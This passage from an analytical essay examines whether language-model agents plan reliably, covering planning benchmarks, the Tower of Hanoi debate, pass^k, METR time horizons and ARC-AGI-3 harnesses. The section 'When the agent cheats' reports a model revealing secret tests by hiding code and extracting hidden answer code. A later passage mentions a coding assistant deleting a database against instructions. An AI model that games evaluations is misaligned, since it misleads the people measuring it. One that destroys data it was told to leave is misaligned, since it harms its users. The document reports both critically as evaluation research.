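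GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer tasks when they were disguised. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer overall, and it did better on the disguised versions of four of the eight kinds of problem. Chance may explain some of that, since it had only one attempt at each task. It also produced far more reasoning text on the disguised tasks, which suggests that they were harder for it without meaningful names.

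By May 2026, Corrêa and colleagues had added newer models to the paper and retitled it *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 standard tasks, while the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini also solved 231 of the disguised tasks, only 14 fewer than in the standard version. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can plan from stated rules without tools, and it is hard to explain as the recall of memorized plans.

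Training may still explain part of the result. The tasks were new versions of existing kinds of problem, and a model may have learned methods that suit those kinds. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that a small model, Gemma 2 9B, became nearly perfect at writing plans without a solver after training on such problems, as long as the test problems resembled the training ones. Replacing the names prevents a model from recognising a problem by its vocabulary, but the model may still recognise its structure.

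The performance also isn't reliable in the everyday sense, since Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 tasks, or about a third. These tasks are very hard, the best planner failed on slightly more of them, and few people could rearrange hundreds of blocks in their heads, so the failures don't show that the model plans worse than a person. But a tool-dependent definition with a 90% threshold on this set of tasks would exclude the model unless it had help. A classical planner is the most obvious help, but it might not be enough, because the planners fail on many of the same kinds of problem.

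The models were also much more expensive to run. GPT-5 cost about $100 for 720 attempts, while LAMA needed one core and 8 gigabytes of memory.

### The Tower of Hanoi

A few months before that comparison, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had published evidence that seemed to point the other way. They tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made steadily larger. The Tower of Hanoi attracted the most attention. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, but may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

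To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 onto it. If T(n) is the number of moves, then T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so n disks take 2^n − 1. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

The models had to write out every move. Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times per model at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks. The models began to fail at seven or eight, and with more disks they almost never succeeded. Near that point, they also began to reason less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even when a model was given the exact algorithm and only had to follow it, it failed at about the same size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

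In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that Claude Opus largely drafted, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. One objection was that, at roughly ten tokens per move, a 12-disk solution fits in 64,000 tokens but a 13-disk solution does not. Lawsen also quoted a model that had described the pattern and then stopped "to avoid making this too long".

Length doesn't explain the failures at eight disks, though, because that solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit and suggests that they chose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues answer this well in their revised paper, which leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks, by showing that the models made illegal moves, whereas stopping early to save space would only leave the list of moves unfinished. The first wrong move typically came at around move 40 with eight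 disks and within about the first 100 moves with ten.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the explanation directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. It still failed consistently at about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks and often repeated legal moves without making progress.

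### Puzzles with no solution

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing, another of the puzzles, was more damaging. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and an actor may be with another actor's agent only if their own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues included such cases and counted them as failures.

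They have since dropped those cases, and they point out that the models were already failing with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. But when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues later tested only solvable versions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

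The solutions help explain this. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this routine moves 100 pairs in 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works, and very few sequences do. The length of a plan is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to find. This also counts against treating the Tower of Hanoi as a severe test of planning, since a short rule determines each move.

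### Small errors or failed reasoning?

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) plausibly explains the models' failure to follow such a simple rule as a build-up of small random errors. Its experiment used ten disks with shuffled labels, to prevent models from reciting a memorised solution, and asked for only the first part of the sequence. The prompt also included a rule for choosing the disk from the position of the last 1 in the move number's binary form. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, for example, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the player moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still fell as the sequence got longer, but in the way one would expect if such errors were building up.

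Such errors can look like a sudden collapse because the number of moves roughly doubles with each disk. If a model reasons the same way at every size and gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks in about 0.003%.

Shojaee and colleagues have evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. They turned off the randomness in DeepSeek R1's word choice, and it still failed at eight disks. That rules out random word choice as the cause but not small errors, because a model's preferred move can also be wrong. However, Claude typically made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks but before move 50 with 12, whereas a constant error rate would produce the first mistake at about the same point in both. So the size of the puzzle probably affects how well a model handles each move.

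If errors on single moves are the main problem, checking each move should largely fix it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a harness that does this for the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The harness makes each move a separate task, discards answers that show signs of trouble, and asks the model repeatedly until one answer leads by a set number of votes. The system completed the puzzle without an error.

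Voting works well because the chance of a wrong result falls very quickly as the required lead grows. Suppose a model is right 99% of the time on each vote, its errors are independent, and there is only one wrong answer to choose. If an answer must lead by three votes, the chance of a million-move solution with no mistakes is about 34%. With a lead of four, it is about 99%. Voting doesn't help with a move that the model usually gets wrong, because the wrong answer would then win. It also mattered that the researchers had divided the puzzle into single moves, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi and much harder for planning a conference.

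### Listing the moves or writing the program

Lawsen's last objection was that the models could solve the puzzle and should have been allowed to give the solution in a shorter form. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and he says he ran too few trials for a proper statistical test.

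Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded programs. They compare the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see whether they understand the method. They also doubt that a model can write complex code or coordinate tools if it can't follow a procedure.

The exam comparison works less well than it seems. A student who can state the method correctly but slips somewhere in a thousand lines of arithmetic has shown understanding, and most teachers would give marks for it. Equally, a student who writes down a famous formula from memory has shown very little, and the program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise. The tests differ in who supplies the method and who carries it out:

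| Test | Source of the method | Who makes the moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues, standard puzzle | The model | The model | Fails from about 8 disks |
| Shojaee and colleagues, algorithm supplied | The researchers | The model | Fails at about the same size |
| Lawsen | The model | A computer running the model's program | Mostly succeeds with 15 disks, in a few trials |
| *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* | The researchers divide the task into single moves | The model, with repeated votes | Succeeds with 20 disks |

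In Chomsky's terms, Shojaee and colleagues measured performance (whether a model could carry out a long procedure without a mistake) and Lawsen measured competence (whether it knew the procedure), so the two results don't conflict. Neither test shows much about whether a model can find a plan for an unfamiliar problem, as an organiser must when a hall booking is cancelled.

The accuracy results are also out of date. In the comparison with LAMA, the language models wrote several valid plans of more than 500 steps. A model needs to get each step right about 99.86% of the time to have even a 50% chance of completing 500 steps.

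### When the program is wrong

Asking models for a program works well for the Tower of Hanoi because they have seen the program before. Huang and colleagues tested models on less familiar problems using ACPBench Hard, a set of 1,040 questions about planning. They focused on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Some questions concern a single step, such as which actions are possible now or what an action would change. Others concern the whole space of possibilities, such as whether a situation could ever arise.

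In one experiment, Qwen3.5-27B had to write a program that listed every reachable state and then answer from the list. On questions about which situations are reachable, it scored 35.4%, compared with 56.9% when it reasoned only in words. The programs failed mostly because the model had described the problem incorrectly, so they searched the wrong states. The model answered correctly on all 325 questions where the program's list was correct. When the researchers supplied a complete and correct list, the score rose to 70.0%. A list with deliberate errors lowered it to 35.8%, so the model often relied on the list it was given.

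Huang and colleagues argue that planning involves two separate abilities: judging single steps and surveying the possibilities. In their preferred statistical model of the scores, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of succeeding at the first multiplied by the chance of succeeding at the second. A language model with a 90% chance on the first and a 20% chance on the second would succeed 18% of the time, so strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability but hardly affected the second. Seven of the eight models that could use a harness for keeping files of visited states and dead ends did no better with it than with plain reasoning.

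The evidence for exactly two abilities is only moderately strong, since assuming two rather than one raised prediction accuracy from 84.7% to 86.1%. The models were also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and Huang and colleagues accept that larger commercial models may behave differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on whole problems suggest that they do. Even so, the experiment with programs shows a limit that applies to any model. Although a program carries out a method exactly and a sound checker rejects every plan that breaks the stated rules, both rely on a correct description of the problem.

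In nearly all of these tests, the researchers wrote that description. The best current models can often plan from such a description without tools, although not yet reliably on the largest problems, and code or a checker can remove many of the remaining mistakes. Classical planning problems and the trip-planning question from Hendrycks and colleagues don't require the model to find out what is possible, such as by asking a caterer what they will accept.

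## How is reliable planning measured?

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that a model can plan, but the tool-dependent definition requires it to plan *reliably*. Reliability means both how likely a system is to succeed at a task and how consistently it succeeds over repeated attempts. Long tasks require high reliability because small errors add up.

### A hundred steps

Suppose that organising the conference takes 100 steps, such as checking a date or entering a price, and that the agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the event, the agent's chance of success is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

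An engineer now adds a checker that catches 90% of errors and lets the agent retry the step once. A step goes right if the first attempt succeeds, or if the checker catches an error and the retry succeeds:

*0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.99891.*

Over 100 steps, that gives about a 90% chance of success. The model still makes an error in one attempt out of 100, so the whole gain came from the harness.

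The calculation assumes that the checker never rejects a correct step, that a retry is as likely to work as a first attempt, and that the agent can undo its mistakes. The result is sensitive to these assumptions:

| Harness | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| No checker | 37% |
| Catches 90% of errors, and 99% of retries work | 90% |
| Catches 50% of errors, and 99% of retries work | 60% |
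| Catches 90% of errors, but only half of retries work | 58% |

The last row is realistic for many models, since a step the model has already failed once is probably harder than average. A checker also helps little if it detects an error only after the agent has acted on it, for example by emailing a wrong date to 40 speakers.

Real projects are also more forgiving than the example, because a caterer who receives an order without a date will ask for one. So 37% isn't a forecast, but the example does show why short demonstrations can mislead. Over ten steps, an agent that is 99% reliable per step succeeds 90% of the time and one that is 99.9% reliable succeeds 99% of the time, a difference that is hard to notice in a few trials. Over 100 steps, they succeed 37% and 90% of the time.

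### Once in eight tries, or eight times out of eight

If an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, but only about a 6% chance of succeeding all eight times. Researchers call the first probability *pass@k* and the second *pass^k*, where k is the number of tries.

Pass@k makes sense when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a sound checker can with plans for moving blocks. It doesn't suit tasks such as holding a conference, which can't be repeated to keep the best result. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for such tasks. In its test, an agent handles requests from shop or airline customers, played by a language model. The agent can look up and change records, and must follow the company's written policy. It succeeds if the final database matches the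 only correct outcome and its replies contain the information the customer needed.

GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single try, but only about 25% in all eight tries. If it had had a 61% chance of completing each task on any try, it would have completed only about 2% of them all eight times. The higher result means it could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever.

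METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The table compares an agent like this with one that has a 50% chance of success on each task.

| Agent | One try | At least once in eight | All eight |
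|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance on every task | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Always succeeds on a third, never on a third, 50% on the rest | 50% | 67% | 33% |

An average success rate can't distinguish these agents. An employer would much prefer the second, because a few trials could be enough to learn which jobs to give it.

Companies now report such scores themselves. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis correctly on all five attempts. Its score on a single attempt would be about 91% if every question were equally hard for it, but only 62.5% if it always got the same questions right. Readers also need the single-attempt score to know which case is closer.

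Pass^k has no natural value of k. A system with a 99% chance of success has a 92% chance of eight successes in a row and a 37% chance of 100, so any imperfect system misses the pass mark if k is large enough. A definition of AGI that uses pass^k has to specify the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

### Do more capable models become steadier?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which require web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. It excluded the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them.

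The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used the results to calculate 12 measures in four groups: consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability, and safety.

Over two years of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could do a task often failed to do it again under the same conditions. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but many did worse when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

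The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than earlier ones, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. On GAIA, though, they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

The measure of consistent outcomes scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does an agent that fails in all five. Four successes out of five score only 0.36. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure this way to separate consistency from ability, but a model can lose points by improving. If it goes from never completing a task to completing it half the time, its score for that task falls from 1 to 0. Some of the apparent lag behind accuracy may therefore come from models that have begun to succeed at tasks they used to fail every time.

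The models still aren't candidates for AGI, because succeeding half the time isn't reliable either. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that other harnesses could give quite different results. A definition that depends on tools would allow a proponent to look for a better harness.

### METR's time horizon

The measures so far treat a five-minute task and a five-day task alike. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced a measure that combines task length with reliability. A system's *50% time horizon* is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. It doesn't measure how long the agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

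METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions, and a program can score the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and resources as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For the other tasks, it uses estimated times.

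The agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is:

*P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β),*

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the point where the same curve passes through 80%.

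METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the task set has few very long tasks and that many of their human completion times are guesses. When METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January, 31 were at least eight hours long, and it had measured human times for only five of those.

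In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that its tasks couldn't give dependable measurements above 16 hours. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortened the model's horizon by about four-fifths, to 3 hours 6 minutes.

The human completion times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, finds that a systematic error in these times as large as the differences between individual people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This helps forecasters, who care about the trend, but a definition with a fixed pass mark depends on the level of the horizons, which is much less certain.

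### Which harness does METR use?

METR tries each model on a small practice set and picks a harness for it, such as Triframe, Claude Code, Codex or ReAct (a simple loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools). It also fixes failures that don't reflect the model's ability, then runs the model on a separate, larger set of tasks.

This is close to the stricter version of the tool-dependent definition, which requires the builder to commit in advance to one harness for every task. But people usually quote a horizon as a property of the model alone.

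METR's change of testing software in January gives some idea of how much the set-up matters. It ran five models on the same tasks in its old system, Vivaria, and in Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. These were the 50% horizons, in minutes:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
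| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

Only GPT-4o and o3 had significantly different success rates in the two systems, and both did better in Vivaria. METR concluded that these models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts. The differences are small compared with the confidence intervals. But METR wasn't trying to build the best possible harness for either system, so the comparison doesn't show how much an engineer could raise a model's horizon by optimizing the harness.

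### From 50% to 99%

Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about language models, objected early to METR's threshold. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, he finds it strange to rate a system by tasks that it gets right only half the time. An employer would certainly want a higher success rate, and it seems possible to use the fitted curve with a higher threshold.

Mythos Preview's 99% horizon is roughly four minutes if its 50% horizon, h, is exactly 16 hours and its 80% horizon is 3.1 hours. For a task of length t, (t ÷ h)^β must equal 1/4 at 80% success, so β is ln 4 ÷ ln(16 ÷ 3.1), or about 0.84. At 99% success, (t ÷ h)^β must equal 1/99, and solving for t gives the four-minute figure.

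That figure is extrapolated rather than measured, because it depends on the assumed shape of the curve far from the points that determine it. If the agent instead has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work, as in the example with 100 steps, the same 16-hour horizon gives a 99% horizon of 14 minutes.

The 99% estimate also depends on the 50% horizon, which METR gives only as a minimum. If the true 50% horizon were 24 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99% horizon would fall below two minutes.

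*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives a more specific reason to distrust the curve at four minutes. It reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about two and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 20 minutes is therefore little harder for an AI than one that takes four. In that range, a tiny change in the required success rate could move the horizon by many minutes.

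Testing for high reliability is difficult because it requires many runs and tasks with almost no errors. An agent with a true success rate of 90% would pass all six of METR's runs on a task 53% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent's success rate is above 99%, a tester needs about 300 runs without a failure. If one task in 100 has a faulty scoring program, even a flawless agent can score only 99%. In January METR removed 15 tasks and rewrote 40 others, generally because the descriptions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or the tasks were easy to cheat on.

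METR gives similar reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. It expects the true figure to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, since those two have grown at similar rates. That is plausible, but the current figure can't be worked out from an expected growth rate alone.

### When the agent cheats

Faulty tasks matter more when agents look for the faults. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct harness and detected more cheating than it had with any public model tested in that harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its early submissions. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

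The model's horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

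Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes is hard to defend. Finding a hidden answer may take skilful planning, but towards a different goal, and an employer would still be without the software. Counting these runs as failures is right for measuring how often the agent does the job it was given, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut.

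The tool-dependent definition requires the system to carry out the task, so runs in which it cheats should count as failures. An intrinsic definition could reasonably treat those runs as uninformative about what the model can do. The set-up may be part of the problem, since METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### Longer tasks and messier ones

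*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports results from a harder set of METR tests. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, says the latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks models can complete has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

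The new tests also include work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A system could therefore have a week-long horizon on software with clear tests and still be unreliable at deciding what is worth building.

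Results from actual workplaces are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. By this measure, agents at OpenAI failed more than half of the tasks that take a person an afternoon.

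In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues from such data that METR's chart badly misleads people about real work. He says that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its internal tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart imply. The gap is large, and METR says that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work and that a long horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. But OpenAI's figures also show rapid progress, with success at the longer tasks nearly tripling in seven months. These figures are the company's estimates about its own agents, and researchers may give agents harder work as the agents improve.

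The gap means that a definition of AGI can't use a single time horizon to measure reliable planning in general. Organising a conference is more like the work at OpenAI than like METR's software tasks, because other people's decisions keep changing the problem. Mistakes in organising a conference also carry penalties, and Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that few of METR's tasks penalise mistakes.

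### What threshold could be justified?

METR's 50% success threshold is a convenient point for reading a curve, but it doesn't imply that 50% is reliable enough for a job. One way to choose a better threshold is to find the success rate at which using the agent would cost less than paying a person.

Suppose that a human organiser charges $2,000 and succeeds 98% of the time, that an agent costs $100, and that a failed conference loses $20,000. The organiser's expected cost is $2,000 plus 2% of $20,000, or $2,400. The agent is cheaper if its own expected cost is lower than that:

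*$100 + (1 − p) × $20,000 < $2,400.*

The agent therefore needs a success rate, p, above 88.5%. If a failed conference would lose $200,000, the agent needs about 97%. As the cost of failure rises, the threshold approaches the human organiser's 98%, because the agent's low price makes up for less of the difference in reliability.

This assumes that the agent's failures are no worse than the organiser's. If they cost three times as much on average, the threshold in the $20,000 example rises from 88.5% to about 96%. Averages can also obscure the most serious failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agents' failures as mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues mention a Replit coding assistant that deleted a working database despite instructions not to. They compare such cases with aviation, where the American regulator's target is one catastrophic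 failure per billion flight hours. A test with a few hundred tasks could not show that an agent meets a standard like that.

The threshold also depends on whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably can be a useful assistant but shouldn't work alone. A person who reviews each booking before the agent pays for it is an expensive additional checker.

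Costs are a good basis for deciding whether to use an agent, but not whether it is AGI. In the example, the threshold falls when organisers charge more, so the same agent could count as AGI in one country and not in another. The same problem would arise if AGI required actual economic consequences. Basing the threshold on human success rates avoids this. Instead of a single pass mark p, each task would have its own, equal to how often skilled people succeed at it with the same number of attempts. The pass mark would be high for tasks people rarely get wrong, such as booking the right date, and lower for tasks they often fail. A uniform pass mark of 99% would exclude many competent professionals.

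Few tests record how often people fail. METR's human times come only from successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that including failed attempts raises the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%, so people fail these tasks often enough to affect the estimates.

For work that no program can score, someone also has to judge what counts as success. Kelly Hong of Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, judged six models on tasks from her own workplace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. This standard is closer to what most people mean by reliable than a 50% horizon is, but it is only one employer's, and a proponent of the tool-dependent definition could fairly ask how often Epoch's employees meet it.

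## How much did the harness change ARC-AGI-3 scores?

When METR changed its testing software, most models' time horizons changed little. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games for AI agents, a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% in September 2026. Earlier models also gained, although a harness that helped nearly solve one game made no difference on another. The scoring rule is part of the explanation, because it heavily penalizes wasted moves.

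### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, and applies Chollet's idea that intelligence is efficiency at learning new skills. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which a player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and makes one move at a time. Depending on the game, a move means pressing one of up to five keys, undoing the last move or clicking on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so fast reactions don't help.

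Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The player has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. Each game has several levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine the rules the player has discovered so far.

Unlike classical planning problems, the games test this kind of discovery. They are still very different from organising a conference, because their rules never change and the player doesn't have to persuade anyone.

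The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games assume only what the designers call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and that things can be inside or outside other things. They contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go". The designers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

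ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, which anyone can play, 55 semi-private games and 55 fully private games. ARC Prize takes its official scores for commercial models from the semi-private set. It calls the set semi-private because the games pass through the companies' servers during a test, so some could leak. The fully private set is for an annual competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten solved each game, even if most failed.

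### How wasted moves lower the score

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people needed. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the agent's number of actions, then:

*level score = (h ÷ a)².*

A level the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The score for a game is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, because luck plays a bigger part in the early levels. In one public game, random moves win the first level once in 355 tries.

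Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 10 actions. An agent finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and then gets stuck.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | Not finished | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | Not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 1.6875 ÷ 15, or 11.25%. It would have scored 40% if it had finished the same three levels in 10 actions each.

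An agent can therefore succeed often and still score low, and a harness can raise the score a lot just by reducing the number of actions. If better memory halves the actions an agent needs for a level, the level score quadruples, even though the agent could already finish the level. ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as the human baseline on a level, to limit the cost of testing. An agent that explores too slowly therefore never reaches the later levels, which carry the most weight.

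On 14 April, soon after the launch, ARC Prize changed the human baseline from the second-best player to the median player (*ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog*, 2026). If the second-best player finished a level in 8 actions and the median player in 12, an agent that took 24 would have scored 11% before the change and 25% after it. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a single unusually efficient run no longer sets the standard for a level.

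The other change raised the cap on each level's score. Previously an agent got no extra credit for beating the baseline, so one slow level kept it from a perfect score. ARC Prize now caps a level at 1.15 times the human baseline, which lets a fast level make up for a slightly slow one. The paper's text gives a maximum level score of 115%, but its formula squares the 1.15, which gives about 132%. Neither maximum can push a game's score above 100%, because a further cap limits it to the weighted share of levels that the agent finished.

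The median also overstates how well a typical person does, because it includes only people who finished the level. If four out of ten people finish a level, in 12, 15, 20 and 30 actions, the baseline is 20, and the six who failed have no effect on it. The baseline has to be a number of actions, and people who gave up don't supply one, so momom2, a pseudonymous forum commenter, is too harsh in accusing ARC Prize of designing the metric to guarantee high human scores. But leaving those people out does mean that an agent with a score of 50% could be doing better than most people.

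### Why ARC Prize excluded task-specific harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best models scored close to zero. The April edition of the paper reports 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest score, and 0.20% for GPT-5.4. These scores came from a minimal set-up, later named the *Standard harness*, which provided no tools. Its prompt told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win, that it should reply with an action, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

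ARC Prize was concerned about two kinds of cheating, both of which can be unintentional. First, a developer who has seen the public games can build the solutions into a harness. ARC Prize demonstrated this by releasing a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Because of this risk, ARC Prize never reports scores on the public games on its official leaderboard. Second, a developer can prepare a system for this type of game in general, by training it on thousands of imitations or giving it good strategies. The system would then do better on games it had never seen, but the improvement would reflect "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" it.

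This is Chollet's penalty for built-in knowledge in another form. ARC Prize compares the ideal test-taker to a person who walks into its testing centre without having heard of the games. It believes a future AGI won't need anyone to prepare it for each new kind of task.

An experiment with outside researchers gave this policy some support. ARC Prize had them build harnesses using three public games, then tested the harnesses on the whole public set, most of which the researchers hadn't seen. A record of earlier boards soon fills a model's context window, so a team from Duke University built a harness that let the model write Python code to search its history and retrieve only what it needed.

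On a variant of the game TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

ARC Prize concludes that the interface wasn't the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could nearly master TR87 with the right help, so it could evidently read the boards and send valid moves. That seems right. ARC Prize also concludes that engineered harnesses are no use for measuring progress towards AGI, because their success on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to others. But TR87 wasn't one of the three games the researchers had worked from, so the harness apparently did carry over very well to one new game, though it failed to carry over to another.

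Perhaps TR87 mainly required keeping track of what had happened, which the harness made easier, while BP35 required an insight that Opus 4.6 couldn't reach with any amount of history. Two games are too few to tell, but they do show that a single average for the harness's effect would be misleading for this model.

### What happened between moves

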